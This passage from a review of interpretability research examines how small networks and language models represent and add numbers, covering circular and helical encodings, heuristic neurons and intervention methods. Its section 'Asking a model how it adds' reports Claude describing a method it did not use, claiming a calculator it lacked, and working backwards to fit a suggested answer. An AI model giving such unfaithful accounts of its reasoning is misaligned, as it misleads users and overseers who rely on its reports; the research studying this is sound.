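Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in training. They trained hundreds of networks and grouped the hidden units by frequency. In both of Zhong's designs, the units tended to respond most strongly when a and b were close together on the circle. This was true even of a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, whose units also formed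 the flat disc expected from averaging two points.

The measurements by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues leave some room for disagreement. The two designs produced similar patterns of hidden activity, but the small differences between them were statistically significant. The designs differed much more on another of Zhong's measures, which compares how the scores respond to small changes in a and in b. Neither this measure nor distance irrelevance could classify every network correctly. They also found that learned attention gives some units an extra term of the kind multiplication produces. A network with learned attention may therefore be partly a Clock, even if most of its units behave like those of a Pizza.

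The disagreement is also about what counts as the same method. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that all these networks carry out one map, which takes two points on a circle to the point whose angle is the sum of theirs. But any network that puts numbers on a circle and adds them correctly must carry out that map, so sharing it means little more than computing the same function with the same kind of encoding. The networks do differ in their intermediate steps. One of their designs kept the two inputs separate instead of adding them at the start, and its scores depended much less on a − b. The scores are therefore better evidence of how confidence depends on a − b than of whether a network is a Clock or a Pizza.

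### Symbols that change their meaning

In these networks each symbol keeps its meaning throughout training, so the network can give it a fixed position on a circle. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) removed this possibility in *In-Context Algebra* by giving the symbols new meanings in each sequence.

Their task uses groups. A group is a set with one associative operation, an identity element, and an inverse for each element. Combining an element with its inverse gives the identity. The integers modulo n form a group under addition for every positive integer n. The rotations and reflections of a square also form a group, but the order of operations matters in this one, because rotating the square and then reflecting it can give a different result from reflecting it first.

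Todd and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on addition modulo each number from 3 to 10 and on the symmetries of the triangle, the square and the regular pentagon. For each sequence, they chose one or more groups at random and assigned their elements to different symbols from a set of 16. The sequence then listed 200 facts about these groups, and the network had to predict the result of each. A short sequence for addition modulo 4 might be:

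mk = m, mm = t, mw = k, mt = ?

If k, m, t and w stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3, the answer is w, because 1 + 2 = 3. In the next sequence, m might stand for 0 or for a reflection of a pentagon. The network learns what a symbol stands for only from the facts in the sequence.

With enough facts, the network's accuracy was close to perfect, and it needed fewer facts for smaller groups. In sequences of 200 facts, it could copy about 90 per cent of the answers from an earlier fact, so Todd and colleagues tested it on sequences in which neither the final question nor its reversed form had appeared before. Its accuracy was still almost perfect, after improving abruptly at one point in training.

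The network also did almost perfectly on three groups with eight elements that were not in its training data. There are five groups of that size, not counting isomorphic copies, and training had included the other two. Todd and colleagues also tried structures that obey fewer laws. The network did fairly well on semigroups, which only have to be associative. It did worse on quasigroups, in which every element appears exactly once in each row and column of the table but the operation need not be associative. Its accuracy collapsed on magmas, which don't have to obey any laws. This is expected, because if a table follows no laws, the other entries give no information about a missing one.

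### How the network finds a missing result

Besides copying facts word for word, Todd and colleagues identified three mechanisms.

If the sequence contains tm = w, the network can copy w as the answer to mt. An attention head, a unit that brings information from earlier in the text, does most of this copying. It does so whether or not the group is commutative, so it can favour a wrong answer in the symmetries of a square, where tm and mt can differ.

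Another mechanism recognises the identity element. The fact mk = m shows that k is the identity, so the answer to kt must be t. When a question contains the identity, one attention head raises the scores of both symbols in the question and another lowers the score of the identity, which leaves the other symbol as the answer.

The third mechanism, which Todd and colleagues call closure-based cancellation, works by elimination. In the short sequence above, the group seems to consist of k, m, t and w. Combining m with other symbols has already given m, t and k. In a group, combining m with different elements always gives different results, so mt can only be w. The researchers tested their account of each mechanism by changing the network's internal states, and the answers generally changed as they expected.

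To find out which laws the network could use, they also wrote sequences that a particular method could solve on its own. The table gives the network's accuracy on these sequences after 50 and 100 facts.

| Method that would give the answer | 50 facts | 100 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the same fact | 100% | 100% |
| Copying the reversed fact | 98% | 99% |
| Recognising the identity | 99% | 100% |
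| Elimination | 97% | 92% |
| Associativity | 60.2% | 56.5% |

The weak result for associativity matters because this law distinguishes groups from other quasigroups. Elimination works in any quasigroup, and the rule for the identity works in any structure with an identity. A network that used only these mechanisms would do well on many questions about groups without having learned associativity. The results for associativity suggest that this network learned only part of the law. Todd and colleagues also note that their mechanisms explain almost all, but not all, of the network's correct answers.

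A test made only of random questions about groups could easily have missed this weakness. When Todd and colleagues excluded questions that the network could answer by copying, identity recognition and elimination were still enough to answer about two thirds of the rest, averaged over sequences of different lengths. Associativity added only about 17 per cent. A test of whether a network has learned a law should therefore include questions that can't be answered without that law.

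### Learning a structure up to isomorphism

Mathematicians say that something is unique "up to isomorphism" when they ignore differences between isomorphic copies. Training forced Todd's network to ignore these differences. It could assign elements to symbols in any one-to-one way, so a method that relied on particular symbols would usually fail. Yan and colleagues tested for this kind of invariance in language models that were already trained, and mostly didn't find it. However, those models had to add long numbers, while Todd's network had to fill in only one entry of a small table at a time.

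The network can also answer correctly when it is impossible to work out what a symbol stands for. In the short sequence, m could be 1 and w could be 3, or the other way round, because swapping 1 and 3 is an automorphism of addition modulo 4. Both readings fit all the facts and give the answer w, so it would be a mistake to look inside the network for a state that represents whether m is 1.

In a limited sense, this comes close to learning what isomorphic copies have in common. The network learned ways of completing the tables of many small groups, but it may never identify which group a sequence describes. It also needs to see much of each table first. The table for ordinary arithmetic is infinite, so a learner has to continue it from rules.

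These mechanisms differ greatly from representing numbers as points on a circle, although the training data included addition modulo 7. A network whose symbols have fixed meanings may learn this group as angles, while one whose symbols keep changing meaning may learn to complete the group's table by elimination. Someone who knew only that both networks had learned addition modulo 7 could not predict which method either would use.

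### Letters that stand for numbers

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) studied a case between these two. They trained a two-layer transformer on addition modulo 59 with 12 variables. A sequence might set c to 1, b to 17 and a to 42, and the model would then have to compute b + 19, which is 36. The letters can take new values in each sequence, but the numbers always keep their meanings.

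Exoo and colleagues kept about 30 per cent of the possible pairs of numbers out of training in every form, so if they left out 1 + 3, they also left out c + 3 whenever c was 1. They also kept certain variables out of certain positions in the sum. The trained network correctly answered 99.4 per cent of the sums with unseen pairs and 99.6 per cent of those with variables in new positions. A network generalised to all pairs of numbers only if it saw at least about a quarter of them in training.

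Inside the network, attention retrieves the number assigned to each letter and passes it to the part that adds. That part receives almost the same input for 17 + 19 and for b + 19 when b is 17. When Exoo and colleagues ran this part alone on every pair of numbers, it got 99.94 per cent of the 3,481 sums right. Its hidden units have the same wave patterns that other researchers found in networks trained only on modular addition.

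The network learned to add numbers before it learned to look up variables. For thousands of training steps in between, it did well on most sums but failed whenever two variables appeared and b was the second, because it could add but couldn't find the value of b in that position. A tester who chose other letters could have missed this fault. It disappeared with further training, although the training data never included b in that position. Exoo and colleagues analysed one training run in detail, and a second run had a similar fault with a different letter.

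Exoo's network and Todd's both answer correctly when letters change their meanings, but Exoo's translates the letters into numbers and adds those, whereas Todd's has no numbers to translate into. A test that only renames variables can't distinguish these strategies. A tester would also have to change what the numerals mean, for instance by giving a network many facts from a table in which 3 and 5 had swapped roles. Exoo's network would probably keep using the usual meanings, because it learned a fixed place for each numeral, while a network trained like Todd's would have to infer the meanings from the facts.

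## How large language models represent and add numbers

A small network trained on modular addition has one known structure to learn, but nobody chooses the structure that a large language model acquires. Researchers have looked for that structure in the vectors that models compute while adding. Outsiders can do this only if a model's weights are public, so most studies use fairly small open models. They also mostly use numbers that the model reads as single tokens, so it has to answer in one step, without written working.

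### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0 per cent.

In GPT-J, part of the vector for a number repeats every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. Another part moves steadily in one direction as the numbers grow from 0 to 99. A circle and a line together make a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe each number's vector with one line and four circles, which have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100:

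helix(a) = C × (a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100))

The bracket contains nine values, and C is a matrix that converts them into a vector of the size the model uses. The number 17, for example, lies seven tenths of the way round the circle of period 10 and opposite the even numbers on the circle of period 2.

The vectors could have this shape without the model using it. To check, the researchers gave GPT-J an addition problem and replaced the vector for the first number with the helix's version of the vector for a different number. For instance, they might replace the 20 in 20 + 5 with the helix for 17 and measure how far the score for 22 rose. The table gives the average rise at the layer where it was largest. For comparison, it also gives the rise from inserting the model's own vector for the new number, and from inserting a version of that vector that keeps only the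 nine directions in which the vectors vary most.

| Task | Model's own vector | Helix | Nine main directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Find x if x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix had 86 per cent of the real vector's effect. It did worse than the nine main directions on the last three tasks, so the vectors must contain something the helix leaves out.

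A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect, so the model's calculation depends on the numbers being in their usual order. Nothing suggests an arrangement like the copy with 3 and 5 exchanged. Tests of inputs and outputs could not have provided this evidence.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found a copy of the natural numbers that holds only over a range. In GPT-J, the helix's line breaks sharply at 100, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. If the line continued for ever, the helix would give every natural number its own place, and the model would have an isomorphic copy of the natural numbers. The circles alone wouldn't be a copy even over a range, because all four periods divide 100. They give a number's remainder on division by 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle.

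Besides attention, each layer of these models has a feed-forward part, made of hidden units called neurons, which processes the information at each position in the text. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for both numbers to the last position. The feed-forward parts of layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn that helix into a score for the answer.

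Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock, after the method for modular addition described by Nanda and colleagues. But they could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one, so their evidence doesn't exclude a method closer to the Pizza. They also accept that a model may use the Clock together with other methods. The helix for the sum had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, although it was the most accurate model of the three.

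### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied some of the same models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* and came to a different conclusion. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B on all four basic operations, and searched the middle and late layers for the neurons that most influenced the answer. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for the model to solve most problems with a given operation.

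Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active for 226 − 68 because the result, 158, lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all answers in that range. Another might respond whenever the first number is even. Several neurons can pick out the answer together even if none does so alone. If one raises the scores of results from 150 to 180, another those of results ending in 8, and a third those of results from 140 to 165, only 158 is raised by all three.

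Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into types like these. When they switched off one type at a time, accuracy on the problems to which it applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95 per cent. Other types still supported the right answer, which partly explains why accuracy didn't fall further. Across copies of Pythia saved during training, the same kinds of neurons developed gradually, with no sign that they replaced an earlier method.

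The researchers call this a bag of heuristics, and contrast it with both a general algorithm and a store of memorised answers. They acknowledge that the figure of 91 per cent depends on the categories they chose. A neuron counted as a match if its pattern overlapped with a category by more than 60 per cent. The experiments in which they switched neurons off are stronger evidence, because they show that the categories predict which problems the model will do worse on.

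On this account, the model has no copy of the numbers, only fragments that together give right answers. Its mistakes don't seem to come from too few fragments applying to a problem. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B got wrong with 50 that it got right, and found that the wrong ones had more relevant neurons on average, though those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total. A tester therefore can't look for the model's mistakes in a gap in the range, such as the untrained block of sums in the experiment with GPT-2.

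### One adder for sums, months and hours

The two accounts partly overlap. A neuron that responds to results ending in 8 is active at every tenth number, and one that responds to even numbers is active at every second, so both could be responding to positions on the helix's circles. A neuron that responds to a range could be responding to position on the line or the largest circle. Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic features exist but regard them as only part of the mechanism. The two accounts differ mainly on whether these responses together form a method that treats every number the same way.

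Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on this point in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to add numbers from 1 to 100 and to answer questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "What is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It does not move six steps round a circle of twelve, although earlier research had shown that language models arrange the months in a circle.

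The researchers showed this by copying part of the model's internal state from one question to another. Copying it from the question about August into an unrelated sum tended to make the model answer 14, and copying it from 6 + 8 into a question about months tended to make it answer February. Transfers from month questions to sums gave the expected number in more than 60 per cent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never made the model name a month.

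Most of the addition takes place in the feed-forward part of layer 18, where 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the total, carry out much of it. Switching them off reduced accuracy on sums from 95 to 24 per cent, whereas switching off all the other neurons in that part of the layer reduced it only to 86 per cent.

The 28 neurons fall into six groups, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group computes the remainder when the sum is divided by the group's period. For 6 + 8, the remainders are 0, 4, 4, 14, 14 and 14. A single neuron responds to certain combinations of inputs and looks like one of Nikankin's heuristics. Together, the neurons in a group indicate the correct position on a circle, as Kantamneni and Tegmark's account predicts.

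The circle of period 100 alone could distinguish all the numbers from 0 to 99, but neighbours on a single large circle are easily confused, as in the small networks. The circle of period 2 puts neighbours such as 17 and 18 on opposite sides. When Feucht and colleagues switched off just the two neurons with period 2, the model gave more probability to the numbers next to the right answer.

All six periods divide 100, so the groups represent 14 and 114 identically. This may explain why copying the state for "six months after August" into a sum sometimes made the model answer 114. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never computes a hundreds digit for months because it isn't needed. In ordinary sums, the hundreds digit must come from something other than these groups.

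The heuristic description seems right for single neurons, and the description in terms of circles seems right for groups of neurons, at least in this layer of this model. Some of the disagreement remains, because Nikankin and colleagues studied four operations and many later layers, where neurons favour particular ranges of answers, and Feucht and colleagues didn't examine how the sum becomes an answer. The evidence for the circles is also limited, because the researchers could change the model's answers by moving its state around the circles only after making them ten times larger. Goodfire, the company where much of this research took place, published a plainer account, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, which calls the story compelling but incomplete for this reason.

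Neither description includes anything that would extend to arbitrarily long numbers. Llama 3.1 8B splits a number with more than three digits into several tokens, so it has to pass carries from one group of digits to the next. The adder in layer 18 might be one stage of that process, like a stage in a 64-bit adder, but these experiments didn't test this.

A tester could also easily mistake Llama's correct answers about months for knowledge of addition modulo 12. Llama answered 82 per cent of these questions correctly when the interval was at most a year, but it does badly when asked directly to calculate modulo 12. Most of its mistakes about months came when the answer fell in the next year, as one would expect if the model adds first and converts afterwards. For some questions that it got wrong, copying its internal state into an addition problem produced the correct total (30 for "twenty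 months after October") in 63 per cent of attempts. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month, which a test that marks only the final answer would not detect.

### Periodic patterns in models that can't use them

Many models have circles with the same periods, but that doesn't necessarily mean they have all discovered the structure of the numbers. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the vectors that models start with, before any layer has processed them. The patterns appear in models as different as GPT-2, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, in several models that don't use the transformer design, and in older systems that only assign vectors to words. They also appear in a plain count of how often each number occurs in a body of text, presumably because people write round numbers more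 often than others.

How often a number appears in text doesn't show whether it is even. To find out which models had learned something more useful than these frequencies, Fu and colleagues trained several kinds of network with about 300 million weights on the same 10 billion tokens of text. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a vector, to predict each number's remainder on division by 2, 5 or 10. On a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect accuracy), the probe scored 96 for division by 2 and 85 for division by 10 in a transformer. In an LSTM, an older kind of network, the probe did no better than guessing, even though the LSTM's pattern with period 10 was stronger than the transformer's.

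For example, suppose a system places each number from 0 to 99 on a line at the sum of its digits. On average, numbers ending in 7 lie one unit further along than numbers ending in 6, so the positions have a pattern with period 10. But 17, 26 and 35 all lie at 8, so knowing that a number lies there is not enough to work out its last digit. Fu and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that a periodic pattern is necessary but not sufficient for reading remainders with a linear probe.

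They also changed the training text to find out what lets the probe read remainders. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random according to the overall frequencies, the transformer still developed the periodic patterns, but the probe could no longer read the remainders. The probe also did much worse when each training passage contained at most two numbers. The models seem to learn remainders from the words and other numbers that appear around each number.

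Training on sums alone can also produce readable remainders, depending on how the model splits numbers into tokens. If each token holds three digits, the last token of an answer is the sum of the last tokens modulo 1000. In 1,600 + 2,700 = 4,300, for example, 600 + 700 is 1,300, which leaves 300. A model with such tokens has to do modular addition, and it develops circular representations of numbers. When every number in the sums was a single token, the model could succeed in several ways, and the structure it learned depended on the method used to adjust its weights.

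Fu and colleagues conclude that periodic patterns are unreliable evidence of modular structure, and they list the study by Nanda and colleagues among those that relied on such evidence. This seems too harsh on Nanda and colleagues, who also removed the frequencies from their network and saw its accuracy collapse. Kantamneni and Tegmark likewise tested the effect of their helix. The warning applies fully to studies that only observe the patterns.

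### The order in which results appear

A model that added column by column would have to find each carry before completing the next digit. Yao Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, looked for this order in Llama 3 8B Instruct, a 32-layer model that correctly answered 97 per cent of sums with up to six digits. Yan trained separate probes on each layer's state just before the model began its answer.

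By layer 14, a probe could distinguish sums of the form a + b, b + a and a + a. The carries in three-digit sums became easier to read from about layer 14. Both the carries and the result were almost perfectly readable by layer 19, which suggests that the model doesn't compute the carries first. The location also fits the finding that Llama 3.1 8B does most of its addition in layer 18. Probes for the separate digits of the answer became fully reliable only after about layer 28. The answer first became the model's leading candidate between layers 23 and 31.

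Yan takes this sequence as evidence of computation rather than recall, but it isn't evidence of the schoolbook method. The two numbers and their total reveal whether there was a carry, so a state that contains all three may make the carries readable even if the model never used them. Probing for the result was also easy, because the probes distinguished sums within narrow ranges such as 500 to 509, where only the last digit differs.

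Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, traced a similar sequence in GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 44 layers. They converted the state after each step into the token the model would have printed if it had stopped there. Numbers became more likely from about layer 9. The right answer began to appear in layer 26 for small sums, but only between layers 35 and 40 for larger ones. In what attention passed to the last position, this method could usually detect only one of the two numbers being added. They suspect that the other was present less explicitly and that the feed-forward parts combined the two.

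The model did well on problems with two numbers but got no more than 12 per cent right on problems with three, such as 75 + 16 − 48. In most of these problems, at most one of the three numbers was visible at the last position. This is a considerable gap, since people who can add two numbers can add a third to the total. However, the model had to answer immediately, and might have managed if it had written down the first total. A test made only of pairs would have missed this problem and any failure of associativity, which concerns three numbers.

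### Numbers as quantities and as strings

Addition uses only some of what a model stores about a number. In an experiment that didn't involve sums, Marjieh and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with two measures of distance. The first was numerical distance on a logarithmic scale, where 10 and 20 are much farther apart than 910 and 920. The second was the number of characters one would have to change to turn one numeral into the other, so 100 is as close to 200 as it is to 101.

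On average, numerical distance alone explained about 61 per cent of the variation in the ratings, string distance alone explained 21 per cent, and both together explained 73 per cent. The share explained by string distance alone fell to 16 per cent when the prompt marked the numerals as integers and rose to 31 per cent when it marked them as strings. The context therefore changed the balance between the two distances but didn't eliminate the effect of either.

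Marjieh and colleagues also found both numerical distance and string distance inside Llama 3.1 8B. The output of a probe trained to read numerical distance correlated at 0.92 with that distance and at 0.39 with string distance. In their task with chemical concentrations, Llama chose the option with similar digits over the one with the closer value in 37 per cent of three-digit cases and 47 per cent of five-digit cases. GPT-4o did so in fewer than 1 per cent of cases at either length, so a model whose ratings mix the two distances doesn't necessarily make wrong decisions.

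These similarity ratings don't reveal a structure that matches arithmetic. A logarithmic scale keeps the numbers in order, but adding two lengths on it multiplies the numbers, as on a slide rule. The closeness of 100 and 200 as strings comes from their digits rather than their values. The same model can still add well, perhaps because it uses the circles for sums and something else for similarity judgements.

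Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, examined how the arrangement changes with the task. They gave BERT, GPT-2 and two versions of Qwen2.5 sentences that used the numbers from 1 to 9 to count things, compare sizes, complete sums or name the next number. They then shifted, rotated and rescaled the nine points representing the numbers in one task to match those from another. The average mismatch was about 0.01, compared with 0.08 to 0.27 after they shuffled the numbers.

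In the version of Qwen2.5 trained on mathematics, most tasks used largely separate directions, although a linear map could usually convert one set of vectors into another. The direction representing whether a number is odd or even was almost at right angles to the one representing its size. The vectors for the words "one" to "nine" occupied a different region from those for the digits but were arranged similarly.

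This finding comes closest to showing isomorphic copies inside a trained model, since a one-to-one matching nearly preserves the relations between points. But those relations are distances, and there are only nine numbers. Two tasks could share this arrangement even if the model used it for addition in only one of them. Hu, Niu and Varma also found that questions about odd numbers and primes fitted the common pattern less well. Kvinge and colleagues likewise found partial, local mathematical structure.

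### Two paths to 95

In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They replaced parts of the model with units called features, which are easier to interpret than neurons, and traced how these features influenced the answer. They found two parallel paths, one that estimates the total and one that determines its last digit.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* compares the second path to a lookup table. A feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 promotes answers that end in 5. A set of such features, one for each pair of last digits, would amount to the table for addition modulo 10.

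The estimate doesn't have to be very accurate, because any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the first path places the total between 88 and 97, the answer has to be 95. The model needn't record a carry, because the estimate determines the tens digit. In the schoolbook method, the carry makes that digit 9 instead of 8.

One of Claude's two paths wraps round after 9 and the other is only approximate, so neither is a copy of the numbers, but together they can give exact answers over a range. Nikankin and colleagues would count the features for last digits as heuristics, and these features also have the period of ten that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe. Claude's mechanism thus resembles what others found in open models, although Anthropic used different methods and Claude's weights are not public.

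### Asking a model how it adds

When asked how it got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Someone who relied on this description would conclude that the model used an algorithm for which the tracing found no evidence.

The model learned to produce answers because training rewarded correct predictions, and it learned to explain sums from texts in which people explain them. Nothing in this process requires its explanation of a sum to match how it computed the answer. Similarly, someone who recalls that 9 × 9 is 81 may justify it by adding nine nines, even though she didn't add them to get the answer.

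A good explanation shows that the model can state the schoolbook method, and a tester could then check whether it can apply the method to a new sum or find a mistake in someone else's working. But the explanation is a second output, and whether it describes how the model reached its earlier answer needs a separate test. Asking for an explanation therefore can't show whether the model used column addition, the two paths, or a deviant rule that agrees with addition on that sum.

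The steps a model writes before its answer can determine that answer, because each step becomes part of the input for the next, but they don't always do so. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude had to find the square root of 0.64 and did calculate the square root of 64, as its written steps implied. In another, it had to find the cosine of 23,423 and claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation, although they caution that their method could have missed one.

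In a third example, the prompt included an answer that a person had supposedly worked out by hand. Claude reasoned backwards from that answer and chose an intermediate value that would lead to it. A tester can detect this without looking inside the model by suggesting a different answer. When the researchers did so, Claude changed its working to reach the new answer. In the square root example, it kept the right value whatever the prompt suggested.

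Mistakes could provide a similar check on the explanation of 36 + 59. A person who adds in columns and forgets the carry will answer 85. A model that estimates the size of the sum and looks up the last digit could answer 85 if its estimate is too low or 105 if it is too high. If a model made both mistakes about equally often on sums of this kind, forgotten carries could explain at most about half of them, even if the model described carrying correctly.

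## What interventions inside a network can and cannot settle

Researchers have learned much of what they know about how GPT-J and Llama add by changing a model's internal state partway through a sum and seeing what happens to the answer. They can use such experiments to tell apart some machines that get every sum right, but not all of them.

### Replacing a number partway through a sum

Suppose an adder receives 3 + 4. Before it combines the numbers, a researcher replaces its state for 3 with the state for 5 from another run, such as 5 + 1. Researchers call this an interchange intervention. If the adder keeps a separate state for each number and adds whatever those states represent, it should now answer 9. Other kinds of machine would give other answers:

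| Machine | Answer to 3 + 4 after the replacement |
|---|---|
| Adds, with a separate state for each number | 9 |
| Adds in the copy with 3 and 5 exchanged | 9 |
| Has a state for 3 that later steps ignore | 7 |
| Merges both numbers into one state and looks up the answer | 6 |

The intervention therefore distinguishes an adder from a machine that looks up stored answers, even if both get every sum right. It doesn't distinguish plain arithmetic from the recoded copy. In the recoded machine, the numeral 5 produces the state 3, and 3 ⊕ 4 is 9, which the decoder leaves unchanged, so the output matches 5 + 4 in plain arithmetic. The researcher copies a state from one of the machine's own runs without having to decide which number it represents.

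Interventions can also distinguish two methods that give the same answer to every question. One machine might work out 1 + 2 + 4 from left to right, and another might add the last two numbers first. Both get 7, and both get 15 for 3 + 5 + 7. If a researcher copies each machine's intermediate total from the second sum into its working for the first, the left-to-right machine computes 8 + 4 = 12, while the other computes 1 + 12 = 13.

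In a language model, the state for a number is usually spread over many units, so researchers train a procedure to find the directions that hold it. Feucht and colleagues did this for Llama 3.1 8B. For example, they copied the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April", which should make the model answer December. Just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, such replacements worked more than 95 per cent of the time. Just after it, the success rate for replacing the month fell by about 80 percentage points, and they could replace the result instead. This supports the other evidence that the model adds in that layer.

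Like any finite test, these experiments could miss a deviant rule that departs from addition only for larger numbers.

### Requiring a concept to have effects

*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) turns part of the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory of concepts into four tests. A system should respond to the right features of the world, represent a concept in the same way each time it occurs, and be able to lose one concept without losing others. Removing a concept should also damage the behaviour that depends on it and no other.

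Lovering and Pavlick tested five image models on 18 invented classes, each defined by a layout, a shape and a kind of outline. The models did well on every test except the one about causes. Lovering and Pavlick cautioned that their method removed only linearly encoded information, and that other methods might give different results.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, also argue that it isn't enough for a part of a model to respond to something. They discuss a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to descriptions of it in many languages. Its strongest responses are only to that bridge, and amplifying it makes the model mention the bridge when answering unrelated questions. A feature for seven would similarly need to respond to both "7" and "seven", respond much less to other numbers,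 and change the model's answers to sums when a researcher alters it.

Beckmann and Queloz say that a model has principled understanding when it stops relying on memorised facts and finds a mechanism that connects them. Evidence from inside a model clearly bears on this, but a researcher still needs to know how strong that evidence is and whether the mechanism an experiment seems to reveal exists.

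### How much evidence a trial provides

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, a preprint from November, give a mathematical answer to the question of how much. They consider claims such as "these two units are enough to carry the running total". For each claim, they look for the mechanism that would make it false but would be hardest to tell apart from the true one. The evidence that an average trial provides against this rival is the information distance, D*:

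D* = max over w of min over θ′ of Σ w(a) × KL(a, θ′)

Here θ′ ranges over the mechanisms that make the claim false, and w(a) is the share of trials that use experiment a. The term KL(a, θ′) is the average evidence against θ′ from one trial of that experiment. It measures how much more probable the results are under the true mechanism, on a logarithmic scale. (Strictly, the minimum also takes in rivals that come arbitrarily close to making the claim false.)

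If D* is greater than zero, experiments can establish the claim. A researcher who is sure to reach a verdict when the claim is true, and who keeps the risk of wrongly asserting it below α, needs at least ln(1/α)/D* trials on average. The earlier rule for tests of random sums is a simple case. Suppose a machine is always right, and the claim is that it gets fewer than 1 per cent of sums wrong. The closest rival gets exactly 1 per cent wrong, so D*, the evidence from each right answer, is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01. For α = 0.05, ln(1/α) is about 3, which gives roughly 300 trials.

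If D* is zero, no number of trials will help. He and colleagues prove that, in this case, any procedure that asserts the claim at most 5 per cent of the time when it is false also asserts it at most 5 per cent of the time when it is true. This applies to the recoded machine, since its answers provide no evidence about whether it exchanges 3 and 5.

He and colleagues also give an example with two networks of noisy units. One contains loops and the other is a simple chain, but after two steps their outputs have exactly the same probabilities for every input. They differ in integrated information, a quantity that a disputed theory identifies with consciousness, which is 0.28 bits in the network with loops and zero in the chain. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 on which network it is after about 17 trials. Recording all four units gives the same odds after about four.

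This tie depends on when the tester reads the output, and He and colleagues note that a different recording or intervention would break it. The tie between plain and recoded arithmetic is harder to break, because recording the internal states would help only if the researcher had already decided which state counts as 3.

### Thirty networks with perfect scores

He and colleagues then trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. This property, called parity, is the sum of the digits modulo 2. All 30 networks got every sequence right.

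To find where a network kept the running parity, He and colleagues let it read three digits, replaced the states of some of its six hidden units with those from another sequence, then let it read three more. Suppose the network has read 1, 1, 0, and the replacement comes from a run on 1, 0, 0. If the remaining digits are 0, 1, 1, the network should now answer odd instead of even. They counted a set of units as sufficient if the network gave the expected answer more than 90 per cent of the time.

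The smallest sufficient set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. (Replacing nothing would succeed half the time, because the two sequences often have the same parity.) Networks with perfect accuracy can therefore differ in how many units carry the parity. All 30 may still use the same algorithm, adding modulo 2, and spread the result over different numbers of units. The number also depends on the 90 per cent threshold, and in one network it fell from four to three during training while accuracy stayed almost perfect.

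The researchers applied the same method to seven language models with up to 7.6 billion weights. The models had to name the capital of a country, answer multiple-choice questions, or work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. Each claim had the form "at most k attention heads are enough to carry the information that determines the answer". The researchers certified 220 of the 223 claims through live experiments, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. For 89 per cent of these, the number of interventions fell within the range they had registered in advance.

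Certification matters because the usual practice is to estimate a set's success rate on a batch of prompts and accept the set if the estimate is above the threshold. When the true rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, this practice with 100 prompts still accepted the set 38 per cent of the time.

None of the language models had to do arithmetic. The only addition in the study is parity, which involves two numbers and no carries. The claims about language models concern only attention heads. In a model like GPT-J, a certified set of heads would show how the numbers reach the adder but not how the adder works. He and colleagues say their certificates would apply equally to other parts of a model, but someone would have to specify a part before anyone could certify that it carries a running total.

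### Many explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether experiments of this kind lead to a single explanation. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and is therefore the same as addition modulo 2. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check for "1 then 0" and "0 then 1" separately.

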